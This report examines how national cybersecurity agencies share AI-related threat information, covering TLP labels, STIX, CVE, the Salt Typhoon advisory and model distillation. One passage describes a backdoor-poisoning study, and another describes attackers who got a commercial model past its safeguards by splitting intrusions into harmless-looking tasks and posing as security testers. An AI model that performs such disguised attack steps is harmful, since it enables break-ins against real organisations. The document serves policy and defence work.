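# International cooperation among national cybersecurity agencies on AI security

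## The agencies and the AI problems they have in common

A national cybersecurity agency is the government body that protects a country's networks and handles serious cyber incidents. It advises ministries and companies, warns them about attacks and helps them recover. In some countries it also inspects organisations and can seek penalties. Because countries use the same software and attackers often operate across borders, these agencies have long shared warnings, technical findings and advice, mostly without a treaty. They now share information about AI in the same way.

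The table below covers the agencies of the G7 countries and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The seven national agencies are the ones that Johnson, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop, lists as signatories of a G7 report on encryption that can withstand quantum computers. ENISA and the European Commission take part in the G7 agencies' work as guests, according to ANSSI's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026).

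| Agency | Parent body | Inside an intelligence service? | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (United States) | Department of Homeland Security | No | Advice; incident response; binding directives to civilian federal agencies |
| NCSC (United Kingdom) | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Yes | Advice; incident response; no regulation |
| Cyber Centre (Canada) | Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals intelligence agency | Yes | Advice; incident response; separate regulators enforce the rules in each sector |
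| ANSSI (France) | General secretariat for defence and national security, under the prime minister | No | Advice; incident response; audits; no fines of its own as of May 2026 |
| BSI (Germany) | Interior Ministry | No | Advice and certification; incident response; supervision of about 30,000 organisations |
| ACN (Italy) | Office of the prime minister | No | Advice; incident response; regulation under EU law |
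| NCO (Japan) | Cabinet Secretariat | No | Strategy, coordination and analysis of incidents |
| ENISA (European Union) | None; an EU agency | No | Advice and support for member states; no power over companies |

The agencies' regulatory powers are changing quickly. Germany's law of December 2025 implements NIS 2, an EU directive that sets security duties for organisations in eighteen sectors. The law raised the number of organisations with such duties from fewer than 5,000 to about 30,000, according to heise online's *On St. Nicholas Day*, and made the BSI their main supervisor. France was still waiting for its own version in May 2026. That month Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told deputies that his staff could carry out about fifty audits a year and had to ask a court for any penalty (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*,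 2026). Once NIS 2 was in force, he expected to supervise some 20,000 organisations, with an independent commission imposing sanctions.

### What an agency may tell a foreign counterpart

An agency's place in government affects its work with other countries because it determines which law governs the information its staff hold. Britain's NCSC is the clearest example. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner* (2023) states that the NCSC has no statutory powers of its own and uses those of GCHQ. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ may disclose information only so far as its own functions require, or for criminal proceedings. An NCSC official who wants to warn the French government about an attack therefore needs to show that the warning serves one of GCHQ's functions. This is not hard to show, because one of those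 functions is advising on how to protect information, and the act allows GCHQ to give that advice to organisations "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere".

Details about victims are harder to pass on. In a 2018 brochure for organisations under attack, the NCSC promised to share a victim's information only with permission, or in highly exceptional circumstances such as a threat to national security. If an incident crosses borders, it may notify foreign partners whose networks are at risk, and it promises to work with the victim on anything commercially sensitive. This should make it much easier to send a foreign agency the internet address an intruder used than an account of what the intruder did inside a named company.

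Under the Canadian statute that governs CSE, the agency may enter into an arrangement with a foreign state's institutions only if its minister approves, after consulting Canada's foreign minister. The provision covers "arrangements" in general, so on its wording even an understanding between two agencies that is not a treaty needs approval. CSE may disclose information about Canadians obtained through its cybersecurity work only to recipients whom CSE's minister has designated, and only where disclosure is necessary to help protect federal systems or others that the minister has designated as important to the Canadian government. A danger to a foreign network would not, by itself, meet that test.

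France made the opposite choice and kept its agency, ANSSI, out of the intelligence services. Strubel defended this before another committee a year earlier (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). He argued that victims let ANSSI into their systems because they know it is not a spy agency. ANSSI does not hand victims' information to the intelligence services, but its staff meet those services daily in a coordination centre known as C4 to compare conclusions and the attack tools they have found.

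ANSSI can recognise a characteristic set of techniques, which French officials call a *mode opératoire d'attaque*, but because it is separate from the intelligence services, it needs help from them, foreign partners and private companies to identify who ordered the attack. The NCSC, by contrast, says in its brochure that access to GCHQ's information helps it identify the attacker and find other victims. An agency inside an intelligence service therefore probably has more information to share with foreign partners but stricter rules about sharing it.

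It is difficult to judge whether separation earns more trust. Strubel was defending his own agency, ANSSI, which does not spy, and the British make much the same claim for the reverse arrangement. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described staying out of regulation as a deliberate decision to keep industry's trust and encourage companies to share information, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers*. The BSI does regulate, and it answers to the Interior Ministry, which also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. Two Green politicians, quoted in heise online's *BSI on Cybersecurity*, want at least parts of the agency made independent to avoid serious conflicts of interest.

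Governments can also require companies to report, which gives agencies more information even when companies don't trust them. Canada passed such a law in June 2026. It is phasing in requirements for designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport to protect their critical systems and report significant incidents (Government of Canada, 2026). The bill required reports to CSE within 72 hours, according to the law firm BLG (2025). Japan has also adopted reporting requirements for critical infrastructure, and its cabinet decided in December 2025 to consolidate the information in the NCO, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy*.

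But compulsory reports come with conditions on their use. *Information sharing* (2025), from the British department for science and technology (DSIT), explains one such condition in a bill that was still before the House of Lords in the autumn of 2026. Anyone who receives information through the bill's reporting regime would need the consent of any identifiable business before passing it on for a purpose outside that regime. A government that collects more reports will therefore not necessarily have more to share with foreign partners.

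### Three problems under one name

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and other systems from attacks that use AI. This presents the agencies with three problems, which differ in who first learns that something is wrong.

One shared problem is attacks on AI systems themselves. Models learn from vast collections of text or images, and an attacker who can slip material into a collection can change what a model learns. In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 doctored documents were enough to make language models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a hidden trigger phrase appeared. The gibberish was harmless, but the number of documents needed was alarmingly small and hardly changed with the size of the model. An attacker may also steal a model's weights, the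 file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

Strubel warned in his 2026 hearing that AI does not yet come with the security guarantees of conventional software. If everybody deploys the same few models, he said, one weakness could affect a large part of the digital economy at once. This is perhaps the best reason for a national agency to care about the security of a foreign company's model.

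Attacks that use AI are more familiar. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) reported in June that attackers already used AI to write more convincing phishing messages, impersonate people with deepfakes and run telephone scams at greater scale. Fraudsters have long posed as chief executives to ask finance clerks for urgent transfers, and AI now lets them imitate the executive's voice. The Centre also described attackers using AI to find several weaknesses and combine them into one attack, and less skilled people attempting operations that used to be beyond them.

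The agencies also share an interest in the flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Suppose a model discovers an unknown flaw in the operating system of a router that ministries in all seven G7 countries use. Even though the router contains no AI and no one has attacked it yet, every agency would want to know about the flaw and to repair its own networks before it became public. The Canadian Cyber Centre warned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, had in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. It also takes part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find such flaws before attackers do.

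Defenders had little time even before that. At Strubel's 2026 hearing, the deputy Antoine Valentin cited an ANSSI finding that 29% of the flaws attackers exploited in 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were published. Strubel thought it unrealistic to try to fix every flaw instantly and argued for systems that can tolerate some flaws for a while. He described AI as accelerating existing trends, not as a complete break. Six weeks later Rajiv Gupta, who heads Canada's Cyber Centre, was more urgent, speaking of a pace that "demands action now". But they agreed about the mechanism, and both expected more attacks.

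### Agencies, institutes, regulators and diplomats

Several other public bodies work on the same problems, and foreign partners do not always know which one to contact. The most important is the AI security institute (called an AI safety institute in some countries), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff check, for example, whether a model could break into a network unaided, or whether a determined user can use prompts to get past its safeguards. They often do this before release, with access granted by the developer. A cybersecurity agency focuses on networks and the people attacking them. It knows which organisations, such as hospitals, have just been attacked, but may know very little about a model that no one has yet used in an attack.

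A country's AI institute and its cybersecurity agency usually sit in different departments. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to DSIT, while the NCSC belongs to GCHQ. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, and CISA is part of Homeland Security. An institute that learns something about a model's hacking capabilities therefore has to pass the finding to another department before the cybersecurity agency can share it with its foreign counterparts. The institute can also tell its own counterparts directly through the network of AI institutes. France is a partial exception because its institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing public bodies that includes ANSSI.

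Germany's BSI both gives advice and enforces duties as a regulator, but Britain separates these roles sharply. When a company reports an incident to the NCSC, staff will remind it that it may have legal obligations. Under the 2023 memorandum, they will not judge whether the company must notify the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, and they will not pass on its information without consent. A foreign agency with regulatory powers could reasonably expect the same caution from the NCSC, though the memorandum covers only the domestic regulator.

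Diplomats negotiate rules of conduct with other states and decide, with their ministers, when to accuse a government in public. In France, as Strubel explained in 2025, only the courts or political authorities formally attribute an attack, never ANSSI. ANSSI's investigators traced a series of attacks between 2020 and 2024, and in April 2025 the foreign minister announced that Russian military intelligence was responsible. This division lets agencies keep discussing technical traces when their governments would rather not accuse anybody.

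### Informal dialogue and what passes through it

Most contact among the agencies is regular, informal dialogue based on trust and consensus, with no treaty, binding duty or permanent secretariat. One example is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (2025) calls a "community of practice". EU members also have a more formal network, CyCLONe, through which the heads of their agencies coordinate during large incidents. It has a basis in EU law and a secretariat at ENISA.

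The agencies cooperate informally, but domestic law still applies. An NCSC official who has known a French colleague for ten years must still comply with the Intelligence Services Act when sharing information. Informality lets the official act quickly and discreetly, or stay silent. A partner who receives nothing cannot point to a duty to share and has no body to complain to.

Agencies exchange three kinds of material. Threat information concerns a particular attacker, attack or flaw. In 2026, for example, Strubel described constant exchanges with Norwegian, Polish and other European colleagues about sabotage, covering both operational findings and assessments of the threat. Good practice is general advice, such as the Canadian Cyber Centre's recommendations to install security patches promptly and to separate key systems so that an intruder cannot move easily between them. Such advice does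 not identify victims or sources, so an agency can publish it.

Assessments of models describe what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards hold. The nearest equivalent in the agencies' older work is the laboratory evaluation behind a product's security certificate, but a certificate is meant for customers to see. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and producing one requires access that a company or government may refuse. It is unclear which of these three is shared between countries when the subject is AI, and which stays with the government or company that produced it.

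## How threat information passes from one agency to another

Threat information usually comes first from a victim. Suppose a telephone company in Germany finds an administrator account on one of its routers that none of its engineers created. The company reports this to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), the technical unit that handles incidents and talks to its foreign counterparts. In Germany, the BSI runs this team. If the incident is significant, the company must report it. The European Union's NIS 2 directive requires member states to ensure that such reports reach their CSIRT or the authority that supervises the company.

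The team's analysts copy the router's settings and logs and look for indicators of compromise, which are traces that would let others recognise the same intruder. For example, if the router sent a file to an unfamiliar internet address and the intruder left a small program behind, the address is one indicator. Another is the program's hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that identifies it. Both are easy to search for, but they soon go out of date because an attacker can rent a new server in an afternoon, and changing a single character of the program produces a different hash. Analysts therefore also write detection rules that look for features an attacker is less likely to alter, such as an odd phrase in the program's code.

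The agency then has to decide what to release, and when. Removing the company's name is easy, but timing is harder because an intruder who learns that someone has found the address will abandon it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory by agencies from 13 countries on the Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon, warns that a partial clean-up can alert the intruders and lead them to hide better on other victims' networks. These hackers often broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to watch for signs of detection. An agency may therefore want to wait until the victim can remove the intruders from the whole network at once.

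Once the agency has labelled the indicators and sent them out, staff in other countries search their own logs for them. A match does not prove a break-in, since several customers may share a rented server and addresses change hands, so the agencies behind the Salt Typhoon advisory told defenders to investigate the addresses before blocking them. If a Dutch team finds the same intruder, it may also discover something the Germans' logs no longer showed, such as how the intruder first got in, and send that back. The agencies behind the advisory called this point of entry a "critical information gap" and asked victims to report what they knew about it.

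When a partner agency does not respond, it is hard to know why. The agency may have found nothing, never looked, or found something it cannot discuss. The procedure also depends on the incident leaving a trace that could appear on another network, and some AI incidents leave no such trace.

### Labels and the originator's consent

Before sending the address, the German team needs to tell recipients who they may share it with. Most teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre introduced it in 1999. A global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), took over standardising it in 2015. The table uses the definitions in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the last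 column applies them to a national CSIRT.

| Label | Who may have the information | What a national CSIRT could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as those at a meeting | Its representative could not even tell a colleague |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Search the agency's own systems and records |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Ask a hospital or telephone company to search its network |
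| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Send it to other security teams, including private ones |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

The difference between the two amber labels matters a great deal for a national team because FIRST counts the organisations it serves as its clients. If the Dutch team receives the address under TLP:AMBER, it can ask every Dutch telephone company at risk to look for the address. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, it can search only its own records, although the intruder may well be in another organisation's network.

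The labels apply a more general rule called originator control, under which whoever supplied information must agree before it goes to a third party. Under FIRST's rules, a recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source, which may also add its own restrictions. Intelligence services apply the same principle to secret documents, where a breach can be a crime. TLP labels don't have that legal force, and the main penalty for ignoring one is that the source stops sharing information. INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes TLP as a system for sensitive but unclassified information, and FIRST says that it is not a formal classification scheme.

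Originator control becomes more cumbersome as information travels. If the Germans got half their evidence from Norway and some more from an American security company, they need consent from both before showing everything to Canada. If either refuses, the Germans can leave out that source's material, but the rest may not make much sense without it.

### Shared formats and numbers for flaws

When an agency emails a list of network addresses, someone at the receiving agency has to copy them into a search tool. Two technical standards remove that step. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a common language for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions between computers. Both grew out of specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS (2021), an industry standards body, published the current versions.

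A STIX file can record an address, the dates when an attacker used it, the program that contacted it and the group that analysts suspect, along with the links among them. According to OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression*, tools that follow the standard must support JSON, a text format that software reads easily. A partner's server can collect new entries over TAXII and feed them into its monitoring tools. Agencies can also post a STIX file on a website, since the format does not depend on TAXII.

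Automation makes sharing faster, but people still have to decide what to share. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) lets the designers of each automated exchange decide how Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels apply there. If an entry is mislabelled, it will reach partners just as quickly.

Publicly known flaws have a separate numbering system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CVE-2023-20198, for example, is a flaw in the software of certain Cisco routers. Salt Typhoon used it to create administrator accounts. The number lets analysts in Tokyo and Ottawa know that they mean the same flaw, whatever the manufacturer or the press calls it.

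Agencies everywhere use these numbers, but the American government pays for the system. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the government might not renew the contract, and The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* describes the argument that followed over who should take charge. CISA insisted that it had the "mandate, mission, and momentum" to lead the programme. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract so that it was no longer close to expiring, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

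This seems to have settled the immediate problem, but not the dependence on one country's budget. O'Flaherty (2026) recalled in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that many experts criticised the system as a single point of failure even after its reprieve. NIS 2 gives Europe a partial alternative by requiring ENISA to maintain a European vulnerability database.

The number of flaws is also a growing problem. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the programme had published more than 67,000 that year by 18 September 2026, and was forecast to reach 96,000 by the end of December. Two months later, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had already passed that forecast. CISA attributes part of the pressure to AI tools that speed up the discovery of flaws. In September it proposed ways to measure the quality of the records,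 but set no targets or deadlines.

A flaw that is not yet public needs more careful handling. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds it tells the manufacturer privately, the manufacturer prepares a fix, and they disclose the flaw on an agreed date. NIS 2 requires each member state to name one CSIRT as a coordinator. The coordinator can act as an intermediary at either side's request, find out who else needs to know, and negotiate the date. It must also protect the finder's anonymity. When a flaw could seriously affect several member states, their coordinators work together where appropriate.

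Secrecy is more important for an unrepaired flaw than for an intruder's address. A leaked address alerts one attacker to hide, while a leaked flaw can be used by anyone with enough skill against every network that has the product. An agency outside the group handling the disclosure may therefore learn of the flaw only when the public does. The large number of discoveries makes disclosure harder to manage because staff have to negotiate more dates with more manufacturers at once.

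### From the Five Eyes to FIRST

The closest channel is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It rests on long habit and on agreements between governments, going back to a 1946 agreement between British and American signals intelligence agencies. In every member country except the United States, the cybersecurity agency is part of the signals intelligence agency, so its staff can use existing secure systems and secrecy rules to discuss classified evidence that they could never send to a wider group under a TLP label.

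The EU's CSIRTs network has the strongest legal basis. National teams have met through it since 2017, according to CERT-FR's *The EU CSIRTs Network*. ENISA provides the secretariat, and the European Commission attends as an observer. NIS 2 tasks the network with exchanging relevant information about incidents, threats and vulnerabilities, and with helping to handle cross-border incidents.

But the directive leaves national teams much discretion. The network discusses a particular incident when a member that might be affected requests it, and considers a joint response when a member asks for one. Other provisions require states to inform each other of significant incidents "where appropriate" and exempt information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests. The law can guarantee a Polish analyst a seat at the meeting and a contact in each member state, but not that those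 contacts will share everything they know. Sharing also depends on trust, which is probably why the directive lists helping to develop "confidence and trust" first among the network's purposes.

FIRST is much wider, with more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its members include national teams and teams from companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung. No treaty or statute obliges them to share anything. The forum is probably better for finding contacts and comparing methods than for sharing fresh evidence from a victim's network.

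Dominioni and Hinkel observe in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) that there is no global network only for national CSIRTs. However, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute organises an annual technical meeting for national teams. The 2026 meeting was part of FIRST's conference in Denver and focused particularly on incident response in the age of AI, according to *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST* (Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency, 2026).

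Officials can also call each other directly. Dominioni and Hinkel, who worked at the UN's disarmament research institute, drew on interviews and surveys with 12 national CSIRTs, including those of Canada, Italy, Japan and Russia. They found that cooperation between two teams usually starts with a memorandum of understanding between countries that already trust each other. The teams often use it for quick, confidential exchanges. These relationships can be fragile, because some of the trust is lost when an employee who knows the foreign team changes jobs. Politics can also interfere, and some teams share information only in return for something, or answer a request only once the incident has reached their own country.

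Information sharing can rely on both law and trust. The NIS 2 directive explicitly allows EU teams to work with those of other countries and requires member states to support this with suitable protocols, including TLP, a set of labels with no legal force of its own.

### The Salt Typhoon advisory

A joint advisory warns of a specific threat in technical detail and is signed by agencies of several countries. It is therefore more sensitive than joint guidance, which gives general advice. The Salt Typhoon advisory of 27 August 2025 shows what agencies can publish when enough of them agree.

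Twenty-three agencies from 13 countries signed it. The countries were the Five Eyes members, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Only eight of the signatories were national cybersecurity agencies. Most of the others were intelligence services, and the rest included police and military bodies. Italy's two intelligence services signed, but its national cybersecurity agency, the ACN, did not.

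France was the only G7 country with no agency among the signatories of the Salt Typhoon advisory. It does join such warnings. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* includes one from May 2025 on Russian military intelligence, published a month after France's foreign minister had publicly blamed the same service for attacks. The Salt Typhoon advisory also made an accusation, linking the hacking to three named Chinese companies that supplied China's army and its Ministry of State Security. ANSSI leaves attribution to politicians and courts, so it may have been unable to sign without a similar decision by the French government. This is a guess, but it fits the order of events in the Russian case.

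In the technical part, NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners listed about 90 internet addresses, the hashes of four programs that the hackers used to move stolen files, and three detection rules. They also identified five flaws by their CVE numbers. Readers could download the indicators as STIX files. The agencies explained how the hackers took over routers at telephone and internet companies, captured traffic from administrators' logins, and used the stolen passwords to gain further access. They also gave the names of the hackers' capture files, such as "tac.pcap", so that network engineers could search for them.

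The whole advisory was labelled TLP:CLEAR, so under originator control every contributor had to agree to the publication of whatever it had supplied. The contributors were 23 agencies, seven companies that the advisory thanks by name, including Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and others that it does not name. Any of them could have withheld information without readers noticing.

The hackers had been active since at least 2021. The listed addresses covered August 2021 to June 2025, and the investigations behind the advisory, in several countries, ran through July 2025, according to CISA (2025). The advisory was therefore published about four years after the oldest listed address and about two months after the newest. Not all of those four years were a delay in sharing, because the agencies had issued earlier warnings and investigators may have found the oldest traces long afterwards in stored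 logs. An address from 2021 is of little use for blocking an attack in 2025, and mainly helps companies check whether the hackers were ever in their networks.

Much of the damage might have been avoidable without secret information. The authors had seen no use of previously unknown flaws, and described the hackers as having "considerable success" with published ones. One of the five CVE numbers dated from 2018. A company that had installed its updates would have fixed that flaw years earlier, although the hackers also exploited weak passwords and trusted connections between providers.

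Publishing the warning let it reach many more people than the signatories could have phoned. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued its own notice the next day, telling defenders to hunt for the hackers in their networks. The campaign had targeted more than 200 American companies across 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). Most of those countries had no agency among the signatories.

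### Why circles stay small

Despite these benefits, agencies don't share widely from the start, partly because each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a piece of information. The chance that none of *n* recipients leaks is 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^n. If each recipient also has an independent 10% chance of finding the same intruder in its country, the chance of at least one such discovery is 1 − 0.9^n.

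| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the other Five Eyes countries) | 8% | 34% |
| 7 (the other six G7 agencies and ENISA) | 13% | 52% |
| 17 (the rest of a group of 18 countries) | 29% | 83% |
| 26 (the other EU countries) | 41% | 94% |

The 2% and 10% figures are illustrative, not measured. Leaks are also not fully independent, because agencies may use the same software and one attacker could exploit it at several of them. A leak can happen without anyone being careless or disloyal. For example, if hackers like Salt Typhoon are reading a recipient's email, they will see the warning about themselves.

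Whether an agency should share threat information with more partners depends on its aim. If it mainly wants another sighting to help it understand the intruder, the benefit of each new recipient falls quickly. The first adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a discovery and the seventeenth adds less than 2, while the added risk of a leak falls only from 2 points to about 1.4. If the aim is to protect every network at risk, warning the seventeenth country matters as much as warning the first. But the country warned gets most of the protection, while a leak would harm the sender's investigation. An agency thinking mainly of its own case will therefore share with fewer partners than would be best for all of them together.

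Agencies usually share threat information first with the partners they trust most, so each further recipient may be more likely to leak it than the last. The harm from a leak also changes over time. Before a victim has removed the intruder, one careless message could ruin months of work, so TLP:RED, which bars recipients from passing the information on, makes sense. Afterwards a leak would do much less harm, and the agency can send the same information to hundreds of teams or publish it.

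## What counts as threat information about AI, and where the usual channels fail

An agency can warn foreign partners about an intruder because the victim has given it signs of the intrusion to look for. In cases involving AI, the most useful evidence may belong to a company that was never broken into, and it may not be in a form that other countries can search for. How serious this problem is depends on whether someone has misused a model, copied one, or used one to find flaws in other software.

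### An espionage campaign run through a commercial model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run software, to break into other organisations' networks. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and affected organisations. It made the case public in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

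The hackers built a framework that split each break-in into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

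Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This presumably leaves out building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part and the one that took the most human effort. People also had to check the results because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Still, Klein thought the same operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

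Suppose one of the victims was a European ministry. Its national CSIRT could collect the intruders' internet addresses and any account they had created, put them in a STIX file and send them to partners as usual. File hashes would be less useful, since the intruders relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. Apart from the speed of the attack, the ministry's logs might contain no sign that a model had chosen the commands. Anthropic had the evidence of that in its accounts, prompts and activity logs. A European agency would have to request this evidence from Anthropic, or from an American agency that had received it and might need Anthropic's consent to share it.

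Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". Klein replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of the model failing. Existing channels can carry the ordinary threat information Beaumont wanted, but they were not designed for the material Easterly requested.

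Outsiders also had to take the attribution largely on trust. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, activity during office hours from nine to six, and a pause on a Chinese holiday, but said he could not reveal everything. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly corroborated the finding. Even a basic figure was hard to check from outside. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

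Anthropic has since shared more indicators. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists domains, an internet address and application package names for a network of fake dating apps. So the lack of indicators in 2025 was at least partly the company's choice.

But such indicators may not stay useful for long. In another case from September, a Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. A hash of the malware could then be out of date before a foreign partner searched for it. Other attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, so the provider's records pointed to an innocent customer. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month this way.

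Anthropic argues that AI providers will increasingly see threats that governments can't. It has an interest in being thought indispensable, but these cases support the claim, though they don't show that providers see everything. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that the leading American companies monitor and report misuse with "mixed success". An attacker can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run it on their own machines. No provider then has any logs, and the victim's agency may never learn that AI was involved. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted in *Beyond the Binary* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of such models after release.

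### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often use this standard technique to make cheaper versions of their own models. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA's notice lists no foreign agency among the issuers.

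According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. Some prompts were meant to make a model write out its reasoning step by step, because this teaches the copy a method as well as an answer. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

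Unauthorised distillation does not require breaking into the developer's network. The model answers questions as it was built to do, so there is no malicious file to identify and often no flaw to patch. The agencies therefore described suspicious behaviour, such as a new account reaching its usage limit immediately instead of building up to it, or a group of accounts sending requests in a coordinated pattern. A foreign agency could easily receive this advice, but could do little with it unless an AI provider in its country had the relevant accounts. This behaviour can also resemble heavy use by an honest company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (Associated Press, 2026).

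The agencies suggested that providers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers, while informing legitimate researchers of any changes. A German company wrongly suspected because it shared a reseller with a distiller might pay for a weakened model without knowing it. If American providers exchanged lists of suspicious accounts, several might repeat the same mistake.

Companies also had the first evidence of distillation attacks. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such attacks in February 2026, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House followed with a memo in April. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

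Anthropic's list of accused companies differs slightly from the government's. Its September report includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name, but leaves out StepFun, which they did name. The lists do not necessarily contradict each other, because each provider sees only its own traffic, but a foreign agency has no independent way to reconcile them.

Some of the missing evidence may be abroad. Anthropic found that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Investigators there might be able to identify the resellers. European agencies have a different reason to care. Xiaomi allegedly fed its own users' conversations to Claude, including names, contact details and company data. Many of those users had reached Xiaomi's models through services common in Europe and the United States.

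The American agencies called for information-sharing that included "allied nations", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. SecureWorld pointed out that they did not specify who should organise it or what legal protection participating companies would have.

The missing foreign signatures are weak evidence that allies disagreed, even though agencies from 13 countries had signed the Salt Typhoon advisory a year earlier. American agencies also issue warnings about ordinary hacking without foreign partners. On 26 August 2026, the NSA and two other American bodies warned about a Chinese hacking group that targeted military and critical infrastructure, and no foreign agency joined them (NSA, 2026). In the distillation case, the models were all American, and there is no public record of whether the United States asked anyone else to sign.

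If the United States did ask allies to join the warning, they had reasons to hesitate. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that this is different from saying Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* reported that the warning came shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI security. An ally might have accepted the technical findings but not wanted to join the accusation.

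The signatures on the September advisory show that no foreign agency publicly vouched for its claims, but not what the agencies told each other in private or who received the warning. TechRadar reported that the State Department had already sent a cable with a global warning about distilled models. The advisory circulated under TLP:CLEAR, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), so any agency could forward it.

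### Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software

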